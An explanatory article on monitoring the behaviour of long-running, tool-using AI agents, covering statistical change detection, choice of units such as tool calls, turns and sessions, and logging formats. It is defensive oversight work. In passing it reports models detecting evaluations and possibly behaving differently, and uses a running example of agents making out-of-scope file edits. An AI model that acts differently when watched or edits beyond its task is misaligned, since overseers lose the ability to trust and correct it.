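# Monitoring the behaviour of long-running, tool-using AI agents when conditions keep changing

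## What is being monitored, and what non-stationarity means

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that repeatedly uses tools to carry out a task. It may run commands on a computer, edit files, search the web or send messages, and a single task can take minutes or days. Monitoring an agent means repeatedly measuring its behaviour in real use to notice when that behaviour changes and to judge whether it is acceptable. Much of the statistics for this comes from industrial quality control, where the classical methods assume a process that stays the same until something goes wrong. Agents fit that assumption badly because their surroundings keep changing and their own actions affect what they encounter later.

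### From a tool call to a trajectory

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs. The software around the model, known as the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out each tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a message and no tool calls.

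A step is one pass through the loop, made up of a model call, the tool calls it makes and their results. A turn is everything from one human input until the agent next stops, and Bolin notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. A session is all the turns in one continuous piece of work between a user and an agent. A run is one execution of an agent on a task, from start to stop. If the user makes one request and never follows up, the turn, run and session are the same.

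The prompt includes the agent's history, so a file the agent read at step 3 can still affect what it does at step 50. But a model can take in only so much text in one call. When a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version (compaction), and the agent continues from that.

A run's trajectory is the record of its steps, and is easy to confuse with the run's result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, when the result to check is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and harness together, so a harness update can change behaviour while the model stays the same.

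A trajectory becomes a tree when an agent starts other agents, called subagents, to do part of the work, as many harnesses allow. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent normally begins with an empty history, works from a task description written by the parent agent, and returns only a summary, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. By default, subagents can start their own subagents up to three layers down, and 20 can run at once, with no limit on the total over a session. If a subagent two layers down edits the wrong file, the main conversation may hold no trace of the edit beyond a summary of a summary, so the monitor needs the logs of every branch.

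These trees can be very wide. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that worked for 28.7 hours on a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate offline monitor reviewed each of the team's actions.

### A running example

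In this invented example, a company runs a coding agent that handles 1,000 sessions a day. The operator watches for one kind of event, in which the agent changes a file outside the scope of its task. For example, a user asks for a fix to a date parser, and the agent also rewrites the deployment settings. The event happens at most once per session.

| Kind of session | Sessions a day | Tool calls per session | Share with an out-of-scope change | Affected sessions a day |
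|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 800 | 10 | 0.5% | 4 |
| Long | 200 | 160 | 5% | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 on average | 1.4% | 14 |

The unit of behaviour is what the operator counts as one item, here a session. The monitored score is the number computed for each unit and tracked over time, here 1 for an affected session and 0 for any other. The task mix is the share of each kind of task in the agent's work, here 80% short tasks and 20% long ones.

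The daily count averages 14. If sessions are independent, its standard deviation is about 3.7, so the count will fall between 7 and 21 on roughly 19 days out of 20 even if nothing has changed.

### Monitoring and evaluation before release

Before release, developers usually put an agent through an evaluation, a set of tasks with defined inputs and criteria for success. Evaluations are repeatable and harm no users, but they can create false confidence if the tasks differ from real use. According to Anthropic's comparison of the two methods, monitoring live use shows what actually happens, including failures nobody thought to test for, but users encounter problems first and there is often no correct answer to grade against.

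Repeating an evaluation more carefully before release still doesn't fully show how an agent will behave afterwards. Agents vary between attempts at the same task, so an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will pass three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. One failure after release is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests.

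In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Yao Xie (2026) describes the shift from testing to monitoring as a change of question, from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?" An operator also needs to know whether the behaviour is acceptable now. In the running example, the rate may have been 1.4% since the first day. A monitor for change would then correctly raise no alarm, even though 14 unwanted edits a day might be far too many. A fall from 14 to 5 would be a large change for the better.

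*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, includes an experiment using a monitor with this limitation. The monitor records the normal ranges of generic statistics, such as how often each kind of object moves or disappears over 500 steps, and raises an alarm when a later run leaves those ranges. It "responds to change, whether or not the program fails". To detect failure, an operator has to add a comparison with a fixed standard, which past data cannot supply.

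How well do organisations do any of this at present? The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 with over 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. In the resulting document, NIST AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement after a system enters at least partial working operation. They sort it into six categories:

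- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
- operations (is the service consistent?)
- human factors (is it transparent to people and of high quality?)
- security
- compliance
- large-scale impacts

Out-of-scope edits belong mainly under functionality, though an edit that an attacker provoked would be a security matter.

Rao and colleagues found agreement that monitoring is necessary but very little agreement on how to do it. Best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent". Participants and papers described trouble setting baselines and thresholds, detecting drift, obtaining reliable labels and collecting logs from distributed systems. There was also no agreement on how often to monitor; one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Practitioners and researchers named these problems in workshops held in April and May 2025 and in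 literature up to June of that year. The document is good evidence that the problems are widespread, but it does not measure how many organisations monitor their systems or how often their monitors work.

### Stationary and non-stationary processes

A sequence of random observations is stationary if the joint distribution of any stretch of it, say ten consecutive values, is the same whether the stretch begins today or three months from now. Non-stationarity is a change in these distributions over time.

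A stationary process can vary from day to day, so variation alone is not evidence of non-stationarity. A stationary process that averages 14 affected sessions a day could easily produce counts of 9, 17 and 13. A process can also become non-stationary while its average stays constant. If affected sessions began to cluster on a few bad days, the joint distribution would change, but the long-run average could remain 14. Some non-stationarity is regular and harmless. Users may bring longer tasks on weekdays than at weekends, in which case it makes sense to compare Mondays with Mondays.

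To say what might be changing in an agent's case, some notation helps. Xie splits each completed interaction into three parts. The model receives a prompt, or more broadly a context, $P_t$; it produces a response $R_t$; and feedback $U_t$ follows from a user, a tool or the environment. Together they form the triple

$$X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t).$$

For a coding agent one can read the three parts as the prompt that the harness assembles, the model's output with its tool calls, and the results of those calls. Write $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ for everything on record before interaction $t$. The response then follows a probability law $Q_t$ that depends on the current prompt and on all of that history. For any set $A$ of possible responses,

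$$\Pr(R_t \in A \mid P_t, \mathcal{F}_{t-1}) = Q_t(A \mid P_t, \mathcal{F}_{t-1}).$$

The law $Q_t$ reflects the model, the rule for sampling its output, any retrieval system and the conditions of deployment. The prompt may depend on what came before. The monitor computes a score $Z_t = \phi_t(X_t, \mathcal{F}_{t-1})$ from each interaction. In the running example, $\phi_t$ could be a rule that compares the changed files with a list of permitted ones, or a judge, which is a language model that labels or scores an agent's behaviour.

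Xie's article is a discussion piece and reports no experiments. What it contributes is a way to locate a change. Let $A$ be the set of responses that edit a file out of scope. By the ordinary rules of probability,

$$\Pr(R_t \in A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q_t(A \mid P_t, \mathcal{F}_{t-1})\,\right],$$

where the expectation runs over all the prompts and histories that the agent might have at that point. The left-hand side can rise because $Q_t$ has changed, for instance after a model update. It can also rise while $Q_t$ stays exactly as it was, because the prompts and histories have changed. Some of those changes come from outside: *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate agents, lists drift in memory and retrieved context, new tool versions and shifts in environment or workload. Others come from the agent, which may have left behind notes or altered code that its later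 sessions then read.

So an agent can respond to every situation as it did before and still produce a rising score. If the share of long sessions grew, the daily count in the running example would go up even if neither long nor short sessions changed. The operator can't tell directly from live logs whether the agent's responses have changed, because a long history almost never occurs twice and the operator sees only one response to each. The operator therefore reruns fixed tasks, called probe tasks, on a schedule to see whether the agent's behaviour on them has changed.

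### Change within a run and change across runs

The index $t$ can count steps within one run or sessions in order of arrival, and stationarity means something different in each case.

An agent's behaviour normally changes during a run. A coding agent may read files in its early steps, edit them in the middle and run tests at the end. Its history grows as it works, though compaction may suddenly shorten it. A higher rate of edits at step 100 than at step 5 is therefore weak evidence of a problem, and it is more useful to compare step 100 with the same step in similar runs. On this scale, the operator worries that the agent will gradually lose track of its instructions over several hours, and can respond by pausing or stopping the run.

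Across runs, a constant rate is a reasonable first assumption if the task mix holds steady. A model update that makes out-of-scope edits more likely from the first step would shift the daily count, and the operator might respond by withdrawing the update. Either kind of change can occur without the other. For example, agents could deteriorate late in every long session, but if the rate had been the same for months, the daily count would be stable. Where memory or files persist between sessions, what happens in one session can also affect later ones.

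### Baseline, false alarms and detection delay

A monitor detects change by comparing current behaviour with a baseline, which is past or reference behaviour such as last month's sessions or the previous model's results on a set of probe tasks. The size of the baseline affects how often the monitor is wrong. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, as the baseline grew from 5 to 10 to 20 normal episodes of the video game Seaquest, the share of unchanged episodes that set off an alarm fell from 9% to 6% to 3%. The share of missed changes fell from 9% to 2% and then rose to 3%, so most of the benefit beyond ten episodes was fewer false alarms.

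In Xie's notation the alarm sounds at the time

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1, \ldots, Z_t) > b\},$$

that is, as soon as some summary $W_t$ of the scores so far exceeds a threshold $b$. There are many choices of $W_t$. A control chart plots a score over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a set limit, while an e-process is a running measure of evidence against "nothing has changed" that the operator may check at any moment without inflating false alarms.

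Two quantities describe how well such a rule performs. The false alarm rate is how often an alarm sounds although nothing relevant has changed. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a tutorial that Yao Xie co-wrote, start from the average run length, the expected time to an alarm if no change ever occurs:

$$\mathrm{ARL}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau], \qquad \mathrm{FAR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{ARL}(\tau)}.$$

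A rule that raises an alarm once every 50 days on average when nothing has changed has a false alarm rate of 0.02 per day. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that some statisticians set a stricter requirement by limiting the probability of a false alarm, which often makes detection slower.

Detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm it triggers. One common measure takes the average delay for a change at time $n$, given that no alarm has sounded before $n$, and then the worst case over all $n$:

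$$\mathrm{CADD}(\tau) = \sup_{n \ge 1} \mathbb{E}_n[\tau - n \mid \tau \ge n].$$

Improving one of these two quantities worsens the other. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated sequence whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to notice by eye. With the threshold at 2, their procedure detects the change after 60 further observations. Halving the threshold would detect the change sooner, but it would also cause a false alarm at observation 112.

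Both definitions need care when applied to agents. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\infty$ refers to a world in which the baseline holds for ever, but an agent's tasks and tools keep changing, so a calculated false alarm rate can be much too optimistic. Whether a change is "relevant" depends on what the operator wants to know. An influx of long tasks is a real change in the data, but the alarm it causes is a false one for an operator who wants to know about the agent. Xie adds that after a true change the scores may go on shifting and never settle at a new level, which makes the delay harder to predict. In the running example, if the rate doubled overnight to 28 affected sessions a day, each day of delay would bring 14 more sessions with unwanted edits than before the change.

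## Choosing the unit of behaviour

The running example counts sessions, but the same logs could be used to count other units, such as prompts or agent turns. *Codified Context* (2026), which describes coding agents working in one complex codebase, reports 283 sessions containing 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 autonomous agent turns. Suppose 28 of those sessions had each contained one bad edit. The rate would be about 10% of sessions, 1% of prompts or 0.17% of agent turns. All three rates would be correct, but changes in the agent, the harness or the task mix would affect them differently.

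### Tool calls and steps

The tool call is the smallest unit an operator would normally count. It is a specific act, such as deleting a folder or sending an email, with its exact arguments. It is the easiest unit to collect, since the operator doesn't need to know which calls belong together. Tool calls are also plentiful. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset from cloud coding agents on GitHub, contains 28.5 million of them, or 45.6 per session with a non-empty log.

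Judging each tool call separately misses the order and purpose of the calls. An agent might read a file of passwords and later post text to a public web page, and each call could look routine. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *TrajectoryDB*, a proposal for a database of agent trajectories, point out that a sequence can be unsafe even when each action looks acceptable alone. They note that OpenAI saw this in long-running agents and began to monitor the whole trajectory. A single meaningful act can also take several calls, so *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a protocol for labelling agent logs, allows one label to span several tool calls and messages.

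The number of calls also depends on how the agent approaches the task. On one workload in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), Google's Gemma averaged 18.0 model calls per task in thinking mode and 108.8 in instant mode. If every task contained one bad edit, switching from thinking to instant mode would lower the rate of bad edits per model call from 5.6% to 0.9%, even though the number of bad edits stayed the same.

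Counting steps gives similar totals to counting tool calls. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 1.2 tool calls per step in about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. The advantage of using steps is that they link each action to the context the model had when it acted. This context matters because, for example, deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it three steps earlier.

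To do this, the operator has to store or rebuild the prompt behind each step, and the prompts are long. The median step in the same logs included about 119,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier history. Even the full prompt may not be enough, because compaction can remove the instruction that the agent then breaks. Zheng and Yang therefore want the database to reconstruct the history from before a compaction. The operator can detect other failures, such as the agent asking again for information it already has, only by comparing several steps.

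### Turns, and who starts them

A turn covers one act of delegation, so it is the natural unit for questions about supervision, such as how long the agent works unattended. The median turn in the logs of Zhu and colleagues (who call it a request) contains two tool calls, but one in a hundred turns contains 113 or more.

A turn often ends before anyone knows whether it went well. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers and used a language model to classify the users' replies. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts. An operator who scores turns should therefore read the user's next message too.

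To count turns, the operator needs to know which inputs came from a human. Chat formats label each message with a role, but the "user" role contains both a person's messages and those added by the harness, such as reminders, instructions for a skill and scheduled "heartbeats" that wake the agent up. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds tests from real agent logs, separated the two sources in 252,557 sessions from Claude Code and OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. The last two rows of this table are derived from the paper's averages.

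| Average per session | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 52.4 | 22.2 |
| Inputs in the user role | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| Inputs that users wrote | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Inputs that the harness generated | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Tool calls per input in the user role | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Tool calls per input that a user wrote | 9.0 | 6.7 |

Users wrote 74.8% of the user-role inputs in Claude Code but only 30.8% in OpenClaw. An operator who starts a new turn at every user-role input would therefore count about a third more turns than human inputs in Claude Code, and more than three times as many in OpenClaw. Claude Code would then appear to do over three times as much work per turn as OpenClaw, although it does only about a third more per human input. A harness update that added one reminder per session would also immediately shorten the average turn.

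Ignoring every harness message would also be wrong, because a heartbeat can set off real work that nobody asked for at that moment. It makes sense to count such work as its own kind of turn. There can also be an error in the other direction, since Zhu and colleagues note that a message a user sends while the agent is busy reaches the model with the next tool result and so doesn't start a new turn.

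### Sessions, tasks and users

If the unit is a session, it can include both a bad edit and the user's later complaint. To group model calls into sessions, the operator needs an identifier that links them, and it is often missing. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) studied logs from Microsoft's enterprise chat product and found that only about 75 million of 104 million model calls had a valid session identifier.

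Sessions also have no obvious end. In Zheng and Yang's production logs, consecutive requests in the same workflow could be hours or days apart, and the longest sessions lasted weeks. An operator who counts today's sessions tonight will include some unfinished ones. One solution is to treat a session as finished after, say, 24 hours of inactivity, as long as the same rule applies to the baseline.

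Scoring each session only as affected (1) or unaffected (0) hides how long the session was and how often the behaviour occurred. The median session in *TraceLab* has 25 tool calls, the mean is 101.4, and one session in a hundred has 1,438 or more. A score of 1 could mean one bad edit at the first step or thirty bad edits spread over a week.

The whole task is the unit closest to what the user cares about, such as whether the date parser is fixed. Judging a whole task requires a record of the result and of which sessions contributed to it. Baumann and colleagues tried to link sessions to commits, the saved sets of changes in a code project. Some sessions spanned several commits and some commits drew on several sessions, so they could attribute the committed lines unambiguously for only 47.7% of sessions. A failure rate computed from those sessions would cover only the work that was easiest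 to trace. Their dataset also misses many failures, because it excludes sessions whose output the user threw away entirely.

Following a user or an agent over weeks can reveal slow changes, such as a user's growing trust or the effect of notes that an agent keeps between sessions. It requires lasting identifiers and long-term log storage, which reduces privacy. It also produces few data points, and a company with a single long-lived agent has a sample of only one.

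### Counting branches

For most monitoring questions, a subagent's work belongs to the parent's run, because the user made one request, the parent agent delegated part of it, and the subagent may edit the same files. A subagent that rewrites the deployment settings, for example, affects the session. Delegation is common. In *SWE-chat*, the agent delegated at least one task in 48% of Claude Code sessions.

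The logs may not show the connection between a parent agent and its subagents, though. *QwenGyre* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, examines one execution in which Claude Code built a Python software package and called subagents five times. Its model requests form ten candidate trajectories. The subagents began from their own instructions, one of them compacted its history, and one piece of work took two attempts. An operator could count this execution as one run, six agents or ten trajectories, so one bad edit would affect 100%, 17% or 10% of the units. The paper identifies delegation by matching the task description in the parent's tool call to the first message the subagent received.

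Recording the link when the subagent starts is more reliable. *A²E* (2026), an auditing system, stores each operation as a "span" with a start, an end and a link to the operation that caused it. *ClawTrace* (2026) similarly links a subagent's session to the parent's tool call. According to that paper, general-purpose tracing tools treat each subagent as a separate trace, so someone has to add tags by hand to recover the tree.

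A log made for a purpose other than monitoring may also omit the steps of child agents. *Roller* (2026), which collects trajectories to train models, attributes each call to either the root agent or a child agent but includes only the root agent's steps in its main training record.

In the running example, suppose a harness update makes each of the 200 long sessions start three subagents, and the logging system files each subagent as a session. The number of logged sessions rises from 1,000 to 1,600, and the affected share falls from 1.4% to 0.9%, even though users find just as many unwanted edits. To prevent this, the operator can assign every event to its root session, count that session once and keep the branch as a label. If a user forks a session, the steps shared by both branches should count once. For questions about delegation itself, such as whether subagents stick to their task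 descriptions, the operator should count subagent invocations instead.

### Anthropic's study of calls and turns

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used two units of behaviour, the single tool call and the complete session. Thousands of customers run their own agents through Anthropic's public API, which lets outside software call its models. Anthropic could not reliably link those requests into sessions, so it sampled 998,481 single tool calls. It could follow complete sessions in its own product, Claude Code.

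The API sample covers many kinds of agent. Claude classified each call using its context, labelling 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% as seeming to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% as irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%). The involvement figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest-looking calls came from evaluations.

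We can't work out how many sessions contain an irreversible action just from knowing that 0.8% of calls are irreversible. If every session had 100 calls, about 55% of sessions would contain at least one irreversible action if these actions were spread independently over the calls, but only 0.8% would if they were packed into as few sessions as possible.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn. The median was around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January. So the finding that Claude Code was working for longer applies to a very small share of turns.

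Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause of the rise, since they would have produced a jump at each release and the increase was smooth. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because users may move to a new model gradually, which would smooth out a jump. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved. Faster models and parallel subagents work against the rise by shortening turns. Anthropic says the later decline may have come from the user base doubling between January and mid-February, and from users returning from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The study measured the net effect of these changes and could not separate the causes.

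A long turn may also involve little independent decision-making, since a slow set of software tests can produce one. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, tool calls of more than a minute were 4% of calls but took 85% of total tool time.

Anthropic also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval of the agent's actions in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

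If experienced users hand over longer tasks, they have more time to interrupt each turn, so interruptions per turn could rise even if interruptions per minute did not. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as a possible cause of the rise. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who kept using the product, and they may have differed from other users from the start.

*SWE-chat* reports a median turn of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes for its Claude Code sessions. As in Anthropic's study, most turns were short and a few were very long. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than the agent asked (about 3%). The developers in *SWE-chat* all chose to publish their logs, which makes them unusual. An operator is better off measuring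 its own users than using either study's rates as a baseline.

### Length-biased sampling

Anthropic warns that its API sample over-represents deployments that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents that edit files again and again. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. A session with 160 calls is 16 times as likely to supply a randomly chosen call as a session with 10. If $N$ is the number of calls in a session, the average length of the session around a randomly chosen call is

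$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

In the running example this is $(0.8 \times 10^2 + 0.2 \times 160^2)/40 = 130$ calls, although the average session has 40. The 20% of sessions that are long contain 80% of the calls. Real logs are skewed too. In *TraceLab*, the longest 1% of sessions account for at least 14% of all tool calls.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that software engineering accounts for nearly half of tool calls. This describes the volume of agent activity, and software engineering's share of deployments could be much smaller. An analyst can correct the bias by weighting each call by $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of calls in its session, but $N$ is unknown when calls aren't linked to sessions. An operator with session identifiers can avoid the problem by sampling sessions first and then calls within them.

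### When the rates move in opposite directions

Suppose long sessions in the running example rise from 200 to 400 of the 1,000 sessions a day. Out-of-scope changes still occur in 0.5% of short sessions and 5% of long ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short sessions | 800 | 600 |
| Long sessions | 200 | 400 |
| Tool calls | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Affected sessions | 14 | 23 |
| Affected share of sessions | 1.4% | 2.3% |
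| Out-of-scope changes per tool call | 0.035% | 0.033% |

An operator who tracks sessions sees the problem grow by almost two thirds, while one who tracks tool calls sees it improve slightly, even though neither kind of session has changed.

The session and call rates diverge because a long session is ten times as likely as a short one to be affected but contains sixteen times as many calls. Long sessions therefore look safer per call, at 0.031% against 0.05% for short ones. Moving work into long sessions raises the session rate and lowers the call rate.

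Users now find 23 unwanted edits a day, up from 14, and the session rate reflects that increase. Neither rate shows whether the agent has changed. To find out, the operator has to compare earlier and later sessions of similar length, or correct for the changed task mix.

### Calls in one session are not independent

Tool calls in the same session share a user, a task, a set of files and a history, so 40,000 calls from 1,000 sessions a day provide less information than 40,000 independent observations would. In one of the Microsoft products that Arya and colleagues studied, a call to the heaviest class of model was followed by another call to that class 97% of the time.

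Out-of-scope changes happen at most once per session in the running example, so take a different score here: whether a tool call returns an error. An agent with the wrong folder path may fail twenty times in a row. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the score for one call, $m$ the number of calls in the session and $\rho$ the average correlation between two calls in the same session. The variance of the session's average score is then

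$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Z}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,\bigr].$$

The first factor is the variance for independent calls. The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term from survey sampling, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. It arises because each call is paired with $m-1$ others, and each pairing adds some shared variation.

With $m = 160$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is $1 + 159 \times 0.2 = 32.8$, so the session's 160 calls are equivalent to $160/32.8$, or about five, independent observations. Lengthening the session would barely increase this number, which cannot exceed $1/\rho = 5$, but adding a second such session from a different user would double it.

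The result depends heavily on $\rho$, which must be the average correlation over all pairs of calls. If the correlation is 0.2 between neighbouring calls and falls by a factor of five with each further step apart, the same session is equivalent to about 107 independent observations. The operator should therefore estimate $\rho$ from its own logs and include pairs of calls that are far apart.

Ignoring the design effect can cause frequent false alarms. Suppose 200 long sessions a day make 32,000 calls in total, and 20% of those calls return errors. If the calls were independent, the daily error share would have a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. With $\rho = 0.2$, the standard deviation is 1.28 points. If an operator used the smaller figure to set alarm limits three standard deviations either side of the average, the alarm would go off on about 60% of days when nothing had changed.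 The simplest remedy is to compute one number per session and treat the sessions as the observations.

Sessions can be dependent too, especially when they come from the same user. *SWE-chat* has 589 users, with an average of about 30 sessions each. If two sessions by the same user had a correlation of just 0.05, the design effect for a user with 30 sessions would be 2.45. This matters less when the sessions are spread across many people. In a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each.

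### Matching the unit to the question

A workable rule is to choose the smallest unit that contains everything needed to decide whether the event happened, as long as the number of units doesn't depend on how the agent does the work. For out-of-scope edits, a tool call is too small a unit because the call alone doesn't show what the user asked for. A step is also unsuitable because an agent can take more or fewer steps to complete the same request.

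| Question | Unit to count |
|---|---|
| When the agent deletes files, how often does it skip the backup? | Tool calls that delete files |
| How long does the agent work without a human? | Turns, with heartbeats separate |
| How likely is a piece of work to include an unwanted edit? | Sessions, including all subagents |
| Does the user end up with working software? | Tasks |
| Do the agent's stored notes change its behaviour? | Agents, followed over weeks |

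The unit for a rate can differ from the unit for its margin of error. An operator can measure the share of deletions made without a backup, but should calculate the margin of error by treating each session as one observation, or each user if users have many sessions.

The number of tool calls per session is also worth recording, even if the session is the main unit. In the running example, this number rises from 40 to 70 when the long sessions double. The operator could then see that the work had changed before anyone blamed the agent for the extra edits.

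## Turning logs into measures that can be compared

An operator who compares this week's sessions with those from six months ago has to measure both in the same way. The model, harness, tools and logging software may all have changed since then, and some of these changes alter the measurements without altering what the agent does.

### What to record

To recompute a measure later, the operator needs to have logged:

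- the tree of steps, with a link from each subagent to the tool call that started it
- the name, arguments and result of every tool call
- the origin of each message (a human, the harness or an agent)
- the versions of the model, harness and tools, and the standing instructions

In the running example, the log has to include the arguments because tool names alone would show "edit file" both when the agent fixes the date parser and when it rewrites the deployment settings.

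Two published formats cover most of this list. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common names for the data that programs record about their own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's version, the conversation, the model the harness requested and the model that answered. A request for "gpt-4" may get a response from "gpt-4-0613", so an operator who logs only the request could miss a change of model. Messages and standing instructions are opt-in fields, and so are tool definitions, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*. Unless the operator turns these fields on, the logs may not show what the agent had been told.

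The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) is a file format for whole trajectories. Harbor, a framework for evaluating agents, converts logs from Claude Code, Codex and several other agents into this format. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes a file that gives the agent's name, version and model, followed by numbered steps. Each step has a source (system, user or agent), and each tool result carries the identifier of the call that produced it. The Go project's implementation can also store subagents' trajectories inside the parent agent's.

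A log can still contain errors after it is converted to ATIF. According to the library's page on PyPI, a validator can check that the steps are in order and that results match tool calls. But it can't check whether a "user" message came from a person or was a heartbeat from the harness. Arize, a monitoring company, notes that Harbor splits a session over several files when the model's context fills up, so counting files would count the longest sessions more than once.

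Log formats keep changing too. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions were still in development in August 2026, with no official release. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. A query that used the old name would find nothing in new logs, so the agent would seem to have stopped working. Keeping the raw logs is therefore worthwhile, because the operator can then run a new parser over old sessions as well.

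### From calls to categories

Here is an invented log from the running example, in which the user has asked for a fix to the date parser.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Category | Follows an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the date parser | Found in `dates.py` | Exploration | No |
| 2 | Edit `dates.py` | Saved | Modification | No |
| 3 | Run tests | Two fail | Test | No |
| 4 | Edit `dates.py` | Saved | Modification | Yes |
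| 5 | Run tests | One fails | Test | No |
| 6 | Edit `deploy/settings.yaml` | Saved | Modification | Yes |
| 7 | Run tests | All pass | Test | No |

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents across 43 harnesses, which the paper calls frameworks. The harnesses had no common log format, so the researchers used 45 parsers. They matched each action against 184 patterns to place it in one of six categories: exploration, modification, test, navigation, utility or unknown. A search with `grep` and a search with a harness's own tool both count as exploration.

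The researchers checked these rules against 500 hand-labelled turns and found a Cohen's kappa above 0.85. Kappa is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025), an earlier study, relied more on human judgement. It converted 120 trajectories from three agents, with 2,822 steps in total, into sequences of thoughts, actions and results. It assigned known tools to eight categories automatically and sorted the remaining actions by hand. Runs of four consecutive actions showed that failed attempts often repeated the same action or proposed one fix after another without testing.

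Bouzenia and Pradel left out about 8.3% of the actions, which fitted none of the eight categories. Some were malformed actions that the agent's own software had failed to parse. A monitor should keep such actions as a separate category, since the operator may need to know if they become more frequent. Leaving them out also makes the actions before and after them look consecutive.

Rules work well for classifying commands but are hard to use for planning or reflection, which appear in the agent's text. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose Act·ONOMY, a taxonomy that covers both. It has 10 actions, such as planning, retrieval and reflecting, which divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. They built it from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers.

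To apply it, a judge reads each turn and picks out quotes that indicate a behaviour. It labels each quote at all three levels, consulting a library of ambiguous cases that people have settled. Software then counts the labels to produce a profile of the trajectory. In one failed run, the labels showed that the agent had recognised it couldn't test its fix and submitted it anyway. The same pattern appeared in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

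The labels are much more reliable at the top level than at the finer ones, as the kappas from Gao and colleagues' tests show.

| Labellers | Quotes | 10 actions | 46 sub-actions | 120 finer categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 90 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Human and model (three models) | 36 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.27–0.33 |
| All three models | 523 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

On the finest categories, the models agree with one another far more than people agree with one another or with the models, so high agreement between judges is weak evidence that their labels are right. Labelling is difficult partly because the categories overlap. For example, step 4 in the log above could be "modify digital objects", which belongs to the action *grounding*, or "rewrite code after bug fix", which belongs to *executing*.

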